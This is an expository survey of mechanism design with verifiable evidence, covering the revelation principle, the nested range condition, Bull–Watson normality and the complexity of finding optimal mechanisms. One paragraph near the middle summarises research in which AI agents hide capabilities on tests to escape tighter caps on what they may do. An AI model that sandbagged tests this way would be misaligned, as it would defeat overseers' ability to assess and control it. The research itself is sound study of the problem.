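# Mechanism Design with Hard Evidence: When Verifiable Proof Can Deter Misreporting

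## Reports, proof and the designer's problem

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that studies how to write rules for a decision when the people it affects hold the information it should depend on. A government wants to build a bridge only if citizens value it enough, and an auctioneer may want to sell to the bidder who values the object most. But citizens and bidders have their own interests and may misreport what they know. In the standard theory, they can say anything and nobody can check. Economists who study hard evidence instead assume that some people can support their claims with proof that others could not produce, such as a receipt or a cancelled cheque. They try to work out which decision rules such proof makes possible and when it deters misreporting.

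### The basic model

The designer fixes in advance how reports and evidence lead to a decision. The designer may be a government, a seller, or two firms writing a contract for a court to enforce. The agents are the people with the information. An agent's type is everything the agent privately knows, including their preferences and the evidence they hold. The state is the full set of relevant facts. In some models, each agent knows only their own type and has beliefs about the types of others. In models of complete information, all agents know the state and only the designer does not.

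A social choice function is the rule the designer wants to carry out. It gives an outcome for each type or state. Since the designer cannot see the state, the designer has to use a mechanism, a procedure that turns messages (and, later on, evidence) into an outcome. Auctions, elections and even a form with one box to tick are mechanisms.

Economists predict what agents will do in a mechanism by looking for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing their strategy while the others keep theirs. When agents do not know one another's types, a strategy specifies a message for each type the agent might have, and each agent maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs about the others. An equilibrium in these strategies is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

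In a direct mechanism the only message is a report of one's type. It is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is an equilibrium. For a single agent, write u(x, t) for the payoff that type t gets from outcome x, and f for the social choice function. Incentive compatibility then requires, for every true type t and every other type t′,

u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(t′), t).

### The revelation principle and its hidden step

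Mechanisms can have any number of rounds and any kind of message, so there are infinitely many to consider. The revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms with truthful reports, because they can achieve whatever any mechanism can achieve in equilibrium. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize, proves this in a few lines.

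Take any mechanism and one of its equilibria. Let m(t) be the message that type t sends, and let g(m) be the outcome of message m. Define a direct mechanism in which a report of t leads to the outcome f(t) = g(m(t)), as though the designer had sent m(t) on the agent's behalf. In the original equilibrium, type t did at least as well with m(t) as with any other message, including m(t′). So u(g(m(t)), t) ≥ u(g(m(t′)), t), which is the incentive-compatibility condition above. The same argument works for several agents, with expected payoffs in place of payoffs.

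The principle reduces the question of whether any procedure could do this to a list of inequalities to check. But its proof assumes that type t could have sent the message m(t′) and chose not to. This is true with cheap talk, where any type can send any message freely. If m(t′) involves showing something that type t does not have, we cannot infer from the equilibrium whether type t would have preferred the outcome that follows.

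### A rare coin

Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, illustrate hard evidence with an archaeological expedition. A member of the party has found a particular rare coin in state Y but not in state N. If he has the coin, he can show it to an outside enforcer, hide it or throw it away. The enforcer cannot search every place where it might be. The coin is hard evidence because he can show it only in state Y, and he alone decides whether to do so.

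Suppose that the expedition's sponsor wants to pay 100 to a finder and nothing to anyone else. The sponsor can do this by paying whoever shows the coin. But if the sponsor follows the recipe from the proof and replaces the coin with a report, paying 100 to anyone who says "I found it", everyone will say so. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023), in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, use a similar example, in which two types want the same outcome but only one holds the proof needed to get it. They attribute the problem to the theory of games with incomplete information, which John Harsanyi built in 1967 on the assumption that every type has the same strategies available. Their solution, also from Harsanyi, is to formally allow every type to present every piece of evidence, but give a type that lacks the evidence such a terrible payoff for presenting it that it never does. The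 game then has the standard form, and a general version of the revelation principle applies again, provided that the evidence presented counts as part of the outcome. Truthful reporting therefore keeps its place in the theory, but a mechanism with evidence can't always be reduced to one that uses reports alone.

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, had earlier modelled the problem without coins or documents; agents only make reports, but the reports open to an agent depend on the agent's true type. They showed that whether the revelation principle still holds depends on the nested range condition, which requires that if type A can claim to be B, and B can claim to be C, then A can claim to be C. Bull and Watson model evidence explicitly, and the corresponding property in their setting is normality, which holds when each type has one piece of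 evidence that proves as much as everything that type could present.

### Hiding is easier than faking

A man without the coin cannot pass for a finder, but a finder can hide the coin and claim he found nothing. Someone who really found nothing cannot prove it, because empty hands look the same in both cases.

Suppose the sponsor pays a in state Y and b in state N, and the man cares only about money. If he can offer only his word, truthful reporting requires a ≥ b, so that he does not gain by denying a find, and b ≥ a, so that he does not gain by inventing one. Together these give a = b, so the payment cannot depend on whether he found anything. If he must show the coin to claim a find, the second inequality is no longer needed, because he cannot show a coin he does not have. The sponsor can then reward a find by any amount, but still cannot tax it, because the man would hide the coin.

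Bull and Watson (2004), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, point out that a court acts on what the parties choose to bring, whereas economists often assume it can condition payments freely on any fact they label "verifiable". In their example of a debt, the debtor can produce a cancelled cheque only if she paid, and the creditor can produce the bank's notice of a bounced cheque only if the debtor did not pay. Each can also find a friend to testify either way, so that testimony is cheap talk. Showing a document is positive evidence of the state in which it exists, while not showing it is only negative evidence of the other state. If one party alone holds a document that exists only in state a, a contract cannot make that party pay more in state a than in state b, because the holder would not produce it. With two parties and payments that sum to zero, one party can receive more in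 state a than in state b only if that party has positive evidence of a or the other has positive evidence of b.

### When silence counts as bad news

Negative evidence can still be powerful if the audience knows how to interpret it. Two papers from 1981 showed this for sellers who know the quality of their goods. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold anywhere from 0 to 100. The seller may be vague but may not lie, which Grossman justifies by laws against fraud and by the warranties that an honest seller could offer at no cost. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 also does best to say so, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number down to zero. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number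 consistent with what the seller says, taking "at least six" to mean exactly six and silence to mean none.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase, provided that the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

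Besides a ban on lying, the result requires that everyone know which way the seller wants to push the buyer's beliefs. As Milgrom notes, the buyer must also be able, in effect, to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The sponsor in the coin example can't verify this. If the sponsor taxes finders, the people who show nothing include both finders hiding what they found and others with nothing to show, so a sponsor who assumes they are all finders will tax some people who found nothing. Unlike a designer, the buyers in these models don't fix a rule beforehand. They infer what they can from what they hear and decide how much to buy.

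### One good equilibrium, or only good ones

Incentive compatibility makes truth-telling an equilibrium. It does not rule out others. Partial implementation asks that at least one equilibrium of the mechanism give the desired outcomes, and full implementation asks that every equilibrium do so. (Usage varies: Bull and Watson call the first "weak" implementation, whereas the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses "weak" for a version in which every equilibrium must be optimal.)

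An example from Maskin's Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), shows how much the two can differ. An energy authority must choose one energy source for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Both consumers know the state, but the authority does not. They rank the options, best first, as follows.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

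The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, the options that both consumers rank first or second. Suppose it asks each consumer to name the state, chooses the option it wants for that state if they agree, and flips a coin between oil and gas if they don't. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always says "state 2". Bob has the reverse preference, so he always says "state 1". The authority therefore flips a coin in both states.

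Suppose a blackout replaces the coin flip, and both agents rank it below every other outcome. State 1 then has an equilibrium in which both tell the truth and get oil, since either would cause a blackout by deviating. The same threat sustains a second equilibrium in state 1, in which both report "state 2" and get gas. The mechanism therefore partially implements the authority's rule but does not fully implement it. This approach works quite generally, which is why Bull and Watson call partial implementation trivial when there are two or more agents and the designer can threaten them with a sufficiently bad outcome.

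Maskin's own mechanism does better. Alice picks Top or Bottom and Bob picks Left or Right. If Alice picks Top, the outcome is oil when Bob picks Left and coal when he picks Right. If she picks Bottom, the outcome is nuclear power when he picks Left and gas when he picks Right. In state 1 Bob prefers Left whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply is Top, so oil is the only equilibrium outcome. In state 2 Alice prefers Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is Right, which gives gas.

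This works because the rankings change between the states. If Alice and Bob had the same rankings in both, any mechanism that relied only on their reports would give them the same game with the same equilibria in both states, so it could not guarantee oil in one and gas in the other. Evidence can separate states that preferences do not, because it changes the moves available. Suppose that Bob has a document that exists only in state 1, and that the authority chooses oil if he shows it and gas if he does not. Bob prefers oil to gas, so he shows the document whenever he can, and the authority gets the right outcome in every equilibrium. If Alice held the document instead, she would withhold it under the same rule because she prefers gas.

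### Three ways to deter a lie

The coin and Bob's document deter lies because the liar cannot produce the evidence that the claim needs. In such arrangements, the check begins when the agent presents evidence or a rival presents something that contradicts the claim. The designer examines what they present but cannot gather more evidence.

A lie that an agent is able to tell may still fail a test. The designer attaches a test to each claim, such as an examination for people who claim a skill, and anyone who makes the claim must take the test. Liars pass only some of the time. Suppose an agent gets 4 from honesty, 10 from an accepted lie and 0 from a failed test. An agent who cares about the average payoff will then stay honest if a liar's chance of passing is 40 percent or less. The test deters lying only because failing it leaves the agent worse off than honesty would. If an agent who failed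 still got 4, they would risk nothing by lying, however small the chance of passing.

Fines can deter lying even when checks are rare. In an audit, the designer checks a report after receiving it, often at a cost, and can fine the agent if the report is false. With the same numbers, suppose the designer audits one report in ten, an audit always exposes a lie, and an exposed liar gets the honest outcome minus a fine. A fine of 54 lowers the average payoff from lying to 4, the same as from honesty (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (4 − 54) = 4). If the agent can pay a larger fine, the designer can audit even less often.

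In legal discovery, a court orders a party to hand over documents, so the holder no longer decides whether to disclose them. Bull and Watson observe that a strong enough discovery system would ease the problem of negative evidence, but they argue that such a system is typically infeasible. In the coin example, it would require searching every place where the finder might have put the coin.

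## The Green–Laffont model: limits on what each type can claim

Green and Laffont model limits on lying by restricting which types each type can claim to be. Their model has a designer and one agent, whose only message is a claim to be of some type. M(t) is the set of types that type t can claim to be, and it contains t because the agent can always tell the truth. If every type could claim to be any other, reports would be cheap talk. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, gives the example of someone in an online marketplace who can pretend to arrive later than she does, but not earlier. If the types are arrival times, M(t) consists of t and every later time.

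The model leaves open why a type cannot make a particular claim. The agent may lack a document, or an examiner may see through the pretence. All that matters is that the attempt is certain to fail. (Later models replace this certainty with a probability.)

The designer chooses an outcome function g, which attaches an outcome to every claim. Type t then makes whichever claim in M(t) leads to the outcome it likes best. Call this claim φ(t), and suppose that the agent tells the truth unless a lie is strictly better. The mechanism implements a social choice function f if g(φ(t)) = f(t) for every type. It does so truthfully if φ(t) = t for every type as well. In that case g and f are the same function, so f is truthfully implementable exactly when

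u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(t′), t) for every type t and every t′ in M(t).

This is the usual incentive-compatibility condition, except that the designer can ignore lies that the agent is unable to tell.

### A lie that helps the designer

Suppose three types all want a grant. The designer wants to give it to types 2 and 3, but not to type 1. Type 1 can claim to be 1 or 2, type 2 can claim to be 2 or 3, and type 3 can only tell the truth. In symbols, M(1) = {1, 2}, M(2) = {2, 3} and M(3) = {3}.

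A truthful mechanism would have to award the grant for the claims "2" and "3", and type 1 would then get it by claiming "2". The designer does better by awarding it only for the claim "3". Type 3 makes that claim truthfully, type 2 makes it falsely, and type 1 cannot make it.

| Type | Can claim | Should get the grant? | If "2" and "3" win | If only "3" wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | no | gets it by claiming "2" | does not get it |
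| 2 | 2, 3 | yes | gets it | gets it by claiming "3" |
| 3 | 3 | yes | gets it | gets it |

Green and Laffont's example has the same structure. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) gives the payoffs. Types 1 and 3 each value the two outcomes at 10 and 15, and type 2 values them at 5 and 10, so every type gains 5 from the better one. Kephart gives a similar example about a crate of produce that may be fresh, decent or rotten. The buyer wants to accept it unless it is rotten. With dyes and scents, the seller can cheaply make rotten produce look decent, or decent produce look fresh, but making rotten produce look fresh costs more than the sale is worth. The buyer should therefore accept only crates that look fresh, and let the seller of a decent crate make it look fresh.

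In the grant example, the designer needs type 2 to be able to lie. If type 2 could only tell the truth, type 1 could make every claim type 2 could make, and no mechanism could give the grant to type 2 without also giving it to type 1.

With three types, there are eight possible rules for who gets the grant. Mechanisms can carry out five of them: the grant can go to nobody, to everybody, to type 1 alone, to types 1 and 2, or to types 2 and 3. By insisting on truthful reports, the designer loses only the last of these. No mechanism can carry out the other three rules. Two of them give the grant to type 3 but not to type 2, who can claim to be type 3. The third gives it to type 2 alone, so the winning claim would have to be "2", which type 1 can also make.

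### The nested range condition

The trouble in the example comes from a gap. Type 1 can claim to be 2, and type 2 can claim to be 3, but type 1 cannot claim to be 3. The nested range condition rules out such gaps. In symbols, for any three types,

if t′ is in M(t) and t″ is in M(t′), then t″ is in M(t).

The condition requires that if one type can claim to be another, it can also make every claim open to that other type. Green and Laffont proved that every implementable social choice function is truthfully implementable if M satisfies this condition, and that at least one is not if M violates it.

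To prove the first part, take any mechanism g that implements f, and let φ(t) be the claim that type t makes in it. Replace g with the direct mechanism that gives outcome f(t) for the claim t. Suppose type t can claim to be t′, so that t′ is in M(t). This claim would bring the outcome f(t′), which type t′ obtained in the original mechanism by claiming φ(t′). Since φ(t′) is in M(t′), the nested range condition implies that φ(t′) is also in M(t). Type t could therefore have claimed φ(t′) in the original mechanism and received f(t′), but chose φ(t) and received f(t). So u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(t′), t), and type t gains nothing by lying. The nested range condition thus guarantees that type t can make the same claim as t′, which is assumed in the standard proof of the revelation principle.

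For the second part, suppose that type a can claim to be b, and b can claim to be c, but a cannot claim to be c. Let every type want a prize, and award it only for the claim "c". Every type that can claim to be c does so, so this mechanism implements the rule "give the prize to exactly those types that can claim to be c". Under that rule, b gets the prize and a does not. A truthful mechanism would have to give the prize to anyone who claims to be b, so a would make that claim and win. Therefore, no truthful mechanism implements the rule.

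The condition concerns only M and must work for all preferences and all social choice functions. When it fails, the theorem guarantees only that, for some preferences, truthful mechanisms cannot implement some social choice function that another mechanism can. A designer who wants a particular rule may still lose nothing by using a truthful mechanism, as with four of the five feasible rules for the grant.

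### Small exaggerations

The nested range condition holds when agents can misreport in only one direction, but by any amount. For example, someone who must prove how much cash they have by showing it can show any smaller amount, but not a larger one. So if one person can pass for a second, and the second for a third, the first can also pass for the third.

It fails when agents can exaggerate a little but not a lot. Suppose that creative accounting lets a firm overstate its income by at most 10 percent. A firm with an income of 100 can claim 110 but not 121, while a firm with 110 can claim 121. A lender who wants to accept only the firm with 110 should ask for 121 and expect that firm to exaggerate. Many real standards may work like this, with a threshold set high because everyone knows that applicants exaggerate.

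Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, examined the economic meaning of the nested range condition and concluded that it "may be too restrictive". Strausz credits them with natural examples of economic settings that violate it. Singh and Wittman therefore dropped the truthfulness requirement and asked which social choice functions a designer can implement. When the agent's preferences satisfy a unanimity condition, they found necessary and sufficient conditions for implementation that apply for any structure of M.

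### What payments change

Singh and Wittman also let the designer pay the agent. Suppose that the grant is worth 5 to every type, and that the designer pays 5 to anyone who claims to be type 1. Type 1 then gets 5 whether it tells the truth or claims "2", so it has no reason to lie. The designer can award the grant for both "2" and "3", and everyone tells the truth. The mechanism that rewards only "3" produces the same allocation without any payments, so a designer with a tight budget may still prefer it, even though type 2 lies.

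With payments, truthful reporting requires

u(f(t), t) + p(t) ≥ u(f(t′), t) + p(t′),

where p(t) is the payment for claiming t. If A and B can each claim to be the other, adding their two inequalities makes the payments cancel. What remains is u(f(A), A) + u(f(B), B) ≥ u(f(B), A) + u(f(A), B). If the two types would gain in total by swapping outcomes, no payments can keep both of them honest. The same holds for longer loops, in which A can claim to be B, B can claim to be C, and so on back to A. Auletta, Penna and colleagues, in *Alternatives to Truthfulness are Hard to Recognize*, show that this is the only obstacle: payments can make truthful reporting optimal if and only if no loop of lies brings a total gain.

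If there are no loops, every social choice function passes this test, and a designer who can use payments can implement any of them, a result Auletta and colleagues credit to Singh and Wittman. The designer can set the payments in order, starting with nothing for the types that can only tell the truth. The types whose only lies are claims to be one of these come next, and the designer pays them enough to make honesty worthwhile. Continuing in this way reaches every type. Later payments never give earlier types a reason to lie, because no type can claim to be one that comes later in the order.

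Singh and Wittman apply partial verification to bilateral trade, where a seller and a buyer each know privately what an object is worth to them. Trade is efficient whenever the buyer values the object more. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under standard assumptions, no mechanism based on cheap talk can guarantee efficient trade unless an outsider subsidises it or someone forces the parties to take part. Singh and Wittman show that partial verification may make efficient trade possible.

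Suppose, for example, the seller has to support a claimed cost with invoices. The seller can understate the true cost by hiding some invoices but cannot overstate it. The price equals the claimed cost, and the buyer decides whether to buy. The seller gains nothing by understating the cost, since any resulting sale would be at a loss. The buyer therefore buys exactly when the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. Without the invoices, the seller would inflate the claimed cost to get a better price, and some worthwhile trades would not happen.

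With payments, the nested range condition is still sufficient for the revelation principle to hold, because the same proof works when the outcome includes a payment. But the condition is no longer necessary. The three types in the grant example violate it, yet payments can make any rule truthful because M has no loops.

In the journal version of their paper, Auletta and colleagues proposed that the exact condition was for the nested range condition to hold on a reduced version of the network of possible lies. Yu (2011), in *Mechanism design with partial verification and revelation principle*, showed that this was wrong, proved a correct characterisation, and gave an example in which the two differ. Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011), in *A response to "Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle"*, accepted the correction and described Yu's condition, called Strong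 Decomposability, as "subtly different and slightly weaker" than theirs. The error did not affect their other results, including those on computation.

### Separating words from proof

The revelation principle applies again if the evidence presented counts as part of the outcome, as Strausz shows for Green and Laffont's model. The agent first names a type in cheap talk. The contract then specifies both an outcome and the verifiable claim that the agent must make to get it. In the grant example, anyone who says "1" gets nothing and must make the claim "1". Anyone who says "2" or "3" gets the grant but must make the claim "3". Type 1 cannot make that claim, so everyone can name their type truthfully. Type 2 still makes the claim "3", but now because the contract requires it.

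These contracts can also achieve outcomes that Green and Laffont's mechanisms cannot. Suppose the grant comes in two forms that agents value equally, and the designer wants to give one form to type 2 and the other to type 3. Both types need the claim "3" to distinguish themselves from type 1, but in Green and Laffont's model each claim leads to a single outcome. Adding a cheap-talk message to the claim lets the designer give the two types different forms.

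Strausz's other example calls for fewer messages instead of more. The sets M are the same, but type 1 prefers outcome y to x, while types 2 and 3 prefer x to y. The designer wants to give every type the outcome it likes less. Green and Laffont's model requires the designer to assign an outcome to the claim "2". If that outcome is x, type 2 makes the claim and gets the outcome it prefers, and if it is y, type 1 does. The designer could succeed by refusing to accept the claim "2", or by attaching to it an outcome that every type dislikes, but might not have the power to do either.

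Kephart, who studies a more general model in which lies have a cost, doubts that this version of the revelation principle helps a designer much in practice. Under it, agents can name their types truthfully, but the designer must still work out which proof to demand from each of them, and that can be the hard part of the problem.

### Searching for the best mechanism

*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) considers a designer who sorts people into classes, such as a lender assessing loan applicants or a university choosing students. All applicants want the best class. The designer attaches a cost to each combination of type and outcome, such as the loss from lending to someone who will default, and wants the mechanism with the lowest expected cost.

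When the only outcomes are accept and reject, a mechanism without lotteries is a list of claims that win acceptance, and it accepts every type that can make at least one of them. If some list accepts exactly the right types, the designer can find one quickly by including every claim that no unwanted type can make. This list works if each wanted type can make at least one of the claims on it. A truthful mechanism must meet a stricter condition, because the claim each wanted type uses must be its own name, and no unwanted type can be able to make that claim.

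Often no list admits exactly the right types. The designer must then weigh the wanted types that each claim lets in against the unwanted ones, and cannot judge claims one at a time because many let in some of the same types. With 30 types there are already more than a billion lists. Zhang and colleagues prove that without the revelation principle, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve a huge range of other problems that have no known fast method. The problem is NP-hard even with two outcomes and identical preferences, with or without lotteries. Small cases such as the grant example remain easy. Strausz's contracts do not help when the choice is between accepting and rejecting, because rejection is already the worst outcome and refusing a claim does no more than rejecting whoever makes it.

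If agents disagree about which outcome is better, it can be hard even to tell whether a given rule is implementable. Auletta and colleagues prove this by translating a logic puzzle into a set of types. The puzzle is to make each of several variables true or false so that every clause, a list of three statements such as "x is true" or "y is false", contains at least one correct statement.

The translation has two outcomes, T and F, and two claims for each variable x, which stand for "x is true" and "x is false". For each variable, one type should get F and can get it only by making one of these two claims. Its own name cannot lead to F, because another type that should get T but prefers F can also claim that name. At least one of the two claims must therefore lead to F, which marks that statement as incorrect. For each clause, another type should get T and can get it only by making one of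 the claims for the clause's three statements, so at least one of those claims must lead to T. A mechanism that implements the rule therefore yields a solution to the puzzle, and any solution yields such a mechanism.

Each type in this proof has at most three possible lies and there are no loops, so the designer could implement the rule with payments. Finding out whether payments are needed can therefore be very hard. If each type has at most one possible lie, a fast method exists for answering this question. Auletta and colleagues left the case of two lies open.

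When M satisfies the nested range condition, the designer only needs to consider truthful mechanisms. If lotteries are possible, the unknowns are the probabilities of each outcome for each type. The truthfulness conditions and the expected cost are linear in these probabilities, so the designer can solve the problem quickly as a linear program. Zhang and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard again without lotteries, even with three outcomes and preferences that fall steadily on either side of each type's favourite.

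They do find a fast way to compute the best truthful mechanism without lotteries when all types value the outcomes the same way. The method represents each type as a chain of pipes, one for each outcome from worst to best. Cutting a pipe assigns that outcome to the type, and the pipe's capacity is the cost of doing so. Other pipes of unlimited capacity connect the chains, so that any cut with finite total capacity gives each type an outcome at least as good as that of any type it can claim to be. The best mechanism corresponds to the cut that stops all flow through the network with the smallest total capacity, and fast algorithms for finding such cuts already exist.

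Ruling out lotteries can leave the designer much worse off. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two types can each claim to be the other, and three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 to both. The designer must give the middle outcome to the first type and must not give it to the second. A coin flip between the best and worst outcomes is worth 2 on average, so the designer can offer it to the second type without giving either type a reason to lie. Without the coin flip, both types must get the same outcome, so the designer cannot meet both requirements. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that a university could hardly make its admissions explicitly random.

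### When it helps to ask

If everyone wants the same thing, a truthful mechanism must treat each type at least as well as any type it can claim to be. Whether reports are useful then depends on whom the designer wants to favour. Suppose that half the applicants for a grant are skilled, and that they can hide their skill but the others cannot fake it. A designer who wants to give 60 to the skilled and 40 to the unskilled can ask applicants which they are, because the skilled would lose 20 by hiding their skill.

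A designer who wants to give 40 to the skilled and 60 to the unskilled learns nothing useful by asking, because the skilled would claim to be unskilled. If the designer's loss is the square of each error, the best grant is then 50 for everyone, the same as without reports.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the nested case to AI agents, which may hide a capability in a test but cannot fake one they lack. (*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends a revelation principle of this kind to settings that unfold over time.) In their example, the designer uses test results to cap what an agent may do, and wants tighter caps for agents whose aims differ more from the designer's. If this bias falls as capability rises, more capable agents get looser caps and have no reason to underperform, so the designer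 does as well as if the agent's capability and bias were known. If bias rises with capability, a capable agent would underperform to escape a tight cap, so testing does no better than setting the best single cap for all agents.

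## The Bull–Watson model: evidence that only the agent can present

Green and Laffont start from a list of the claims that each type can make. Bull and Watson start one step earlier, with the documents and objects that determine which claims are possible. In their 2007 model, an agent sends a message and also presents evidence. Messages are cheap talk, and the designer can invent any of them, but must take as given the evidence available to each type.

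Bull and Watson call presenting evidence an "inalienable" action because only the agent can decide whether to do it. The designer can send a message on the agent's behalf, as in the standard proof of the revelation principle, but cannot present the agent's evidence.

### Evidence sets and mechanisms

Let E(t) be the set of things that type t can present. The agent presents exactly one element of E(t), which may be a bundle of several documents or nothing at all. Bull and Watson use "document" to include objects and tasks that the agent can perform for the designer. They assume that a type that has a piece of evidence can present it without any loss of payoff, and that no other type can present it.

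A piece of evidence proves only that the agent is one of the types that could have presented it. If only types 1 and 2 can present e, then e proves that the agent is type 1 or type 2, but not which. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) therefore names each piece of evidence after the set of states in which it is available.

A mechanism consists of a set of messages and a function g, which gives an outcome g(m, e) for each message m and piece of evidence e. Type t can choose any message, but only evidence in E(t). The mechanism implements f if each type has a message m(t) and evidence e(t) such that g(m(t), e(t)) = f(t) and

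u(f(t), t) ≥ u(g(m, e), t) for every message m and every e in E(t).

When there are several agents, they all send messages and present evidence at the same time, and each compares expected payoffs. Bull and Watson study partial implementation.

### Truthful messages are enough

Their weak revelation result is that if any mechanism of this kind implements f, so does one in which the messages are reports of types and every type reports truthfully.

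The proof stays close to the standard one. Let the new mechanism give the outcome g(m(t′), e) to an agent who reports t′ and presents e. Type t still gets f(t) by reporting t and presenting e(t). If it instead reports t′ and presents any evidence e that it has, it gets an outcome it could have had in the old mechanism by sending m(t′) with the same evidence, and it did not prefer that outcome to f(t).

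The result does not specify which evidence should accompany a truthful report. That evidence, e(t), comes from the old mechanism and may change when the designer wants to implement a different rule.

### Evidence without a fixed meaning

Bull and Watson give an example with three types and two documents, Q and R. Type X has only Q, type Z has only R, and type Y can present either one but not both. We can think of the types as applicants who all want a prize. Q is a qualification, R is a reference, and the application form has room for one attachment.

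| Type | Can attach | If X and Y should win | If Y and Z should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Q | attaches Q and wins | attaches Q and loses |
| Y | Q or R | attaches Q and wins | attaches R and wins |
| Z | R | attaches R and loses | attaches R and wins |

If X and Y should win, Y has to attach Q, because if Y could win with R, Z could also claim to be Y, attach R and win. If Y and Z should win, Y has to attach R, because X could copy an application with Q. So whether Q or R must accompany the message "I am Y" depends on the rule for who should win.

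Allowing only one attachment also limits the designer. Of the eight possible rules for who wins, a mechanism can implement only four: the prize can go to nobody, to everybody, to X and Y, or to Y and Z. It cannot go to Y alone, because X or Z could attach the same document as Y. Allowing a second attachment would make this fifth rule possible, because only Y can attach both documents.

### Normality and maximal evidence

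With two attachments, Y can simply attach both documents under every rule. The pair proves everything that Y could prove, so the designer never needs to ask Y for anything else. An evidence structure is normal if every type has something like this pair. Formally, each type t must have a piece of evidence e\*(t) in E(t) such that, for every type t′,

if e\*(t) is in E(t′), then everything in E(t) is in E(t′).

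Any type that can present e\*(t) can therefore present everything t can, so none of t's other evidence rules out any type that e\*(t) does not. Bull and Watson call e\*(t) the maximal evidence of type t.

Normality holds whenever agents are free to present any combination of the documents they have. Let e\*(t) be the bundle of all of type t's documents. Any type that can present e\*(t) has all of these documents, so it can also present every other bundle that t can.

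This freedom is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose that the only applicants are Y and people with no documents. Then Q and R each prove that the applicant is Y, so each is maximal evidence and one attachment is enough.

### When normality fails

*Direct Implementation with Evidence* describes the freedom to present everything at once as an idealization that ignores limits on time and other constraints. A form may have room for only one attachment, or a court may cap the length of a submission. Doing one task can also prevent an agent from doing another. An athlete may be able to run a fast sprint or a fast marathon on a given afternoon, but not both.

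*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) suggests that time limits matter in debates. In one of its examples, lobbyists can disprove any false state, but each has time to disprove only one. Suppose the possible states are a, b and c, and the true one is a. A lobbyist can rule out b or c, but not both, and so cannot prove a.

Bull and Watson nevertheless argue that real settings commonly satisfy normality. An agent who cannot present every document at once can often do so given more time. They cite a model by Deneckere and Severinov in which an agent can present only one document per period but has many periods. The designer in that model can ask the agent to name a type and then present every available document in turn, and can thereby implement anything that is implementable. Sometimes the designer also set the limit and can relax it, for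 example by adding a second box to the application form.

### The strong revelation result

Bull and Watson prove that, under normality, the designer can use only mechanisms in which every type reports truthfully and presents its maximal evidence, and still implement everything that any mechanism can implement. They call this the strong revelation result.

To see why, take a mechanism that implements f, with messages m(t) and evidence e(t) as before. In the new mechanism, an agent who reports t′ and presents e\*(t′) gets f(t′). An agent who reports t′ with any other evidence e gets g(m(t′), e), as in the old mechanism.

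Suppose type t considers reporting t′ and presenting e\*(t′). It can do this only if e\*(t′) is in E(t), and normality then implies that t can present everything t′ can, including e(t′). In the old mechanism, t could therefore have copied t′ and received f(t′), but f(t) was at least as good for it. Type t also gains nothing from reports with other evidence, because the old mechanism offered it the same outcomes.

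The designer can now decide what counts as proof of each type before choosing a rule. An applicant who claims to be Y but attaches only Q has not proved it. Y may present more than a rule needs, but the extra document does no harm. For example, if X and Y should both win, Q would be enough.

### From documents to claims

Normality also connects this model to Green and Laffont's. Say that type t can claim to be t′ exactly when it can present the maximal evidence of t′. In symbols,

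M(t) = {t′ : e\*(t′) is in E(t)}.

The nested range condition then holds, because if A can present everything B can, and B can present everything C can, then A can present everything C can. Green and Laffont's theorem therefore implies that truthful reports are enough.

With room for two attachments, Y can claim to be X, Y or Z, while X and Z can only tell the truth. A truthful mechanism must give Y the prize if either X or Z gets it. This leaves exactly the five rules found above, so the translation does not change which rules are possible.

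Agents may hold evidence that is not maximal for any type. No claim corresponds to such evidence, but agents can still present it, so the designer must choose an outcome for when they do. If two types both hold this evidence, and the designer wants to give each the outcome that the other prefers, any choice may tempt one of them to present it.

Bull and Watson identify several cases where the translation is exact. With complete information and at least two agents, the designer can ignore an agent who presents unexpected evidence and follow what the others report. With one agent, or with private information, the translation is exact if every type can present some common item, such as nothing at all, and the model includes one extra claim to stand for it. The extra claim is unnecessary if everyone can present the maximal evidence of some type. The man who found no coin is such a type, because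 a man who found one can also show empty hands.

Without normality, no translation into claims about types works in general. In the case with one attachment, for example, if we treated "I am Y" as a single claim that only Y can make, the model would imply that the designer can give the prize to Y alone, which is impossible. Green and Laffont also have a more general model, in which the agent chooses among abstract actions that need not be claims about types. Any setting with hard evidence fits into that model if each action pairs a reported type with a piece of evidence and everyone acts at the same time.

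### Three names for one condition, and a stronger one

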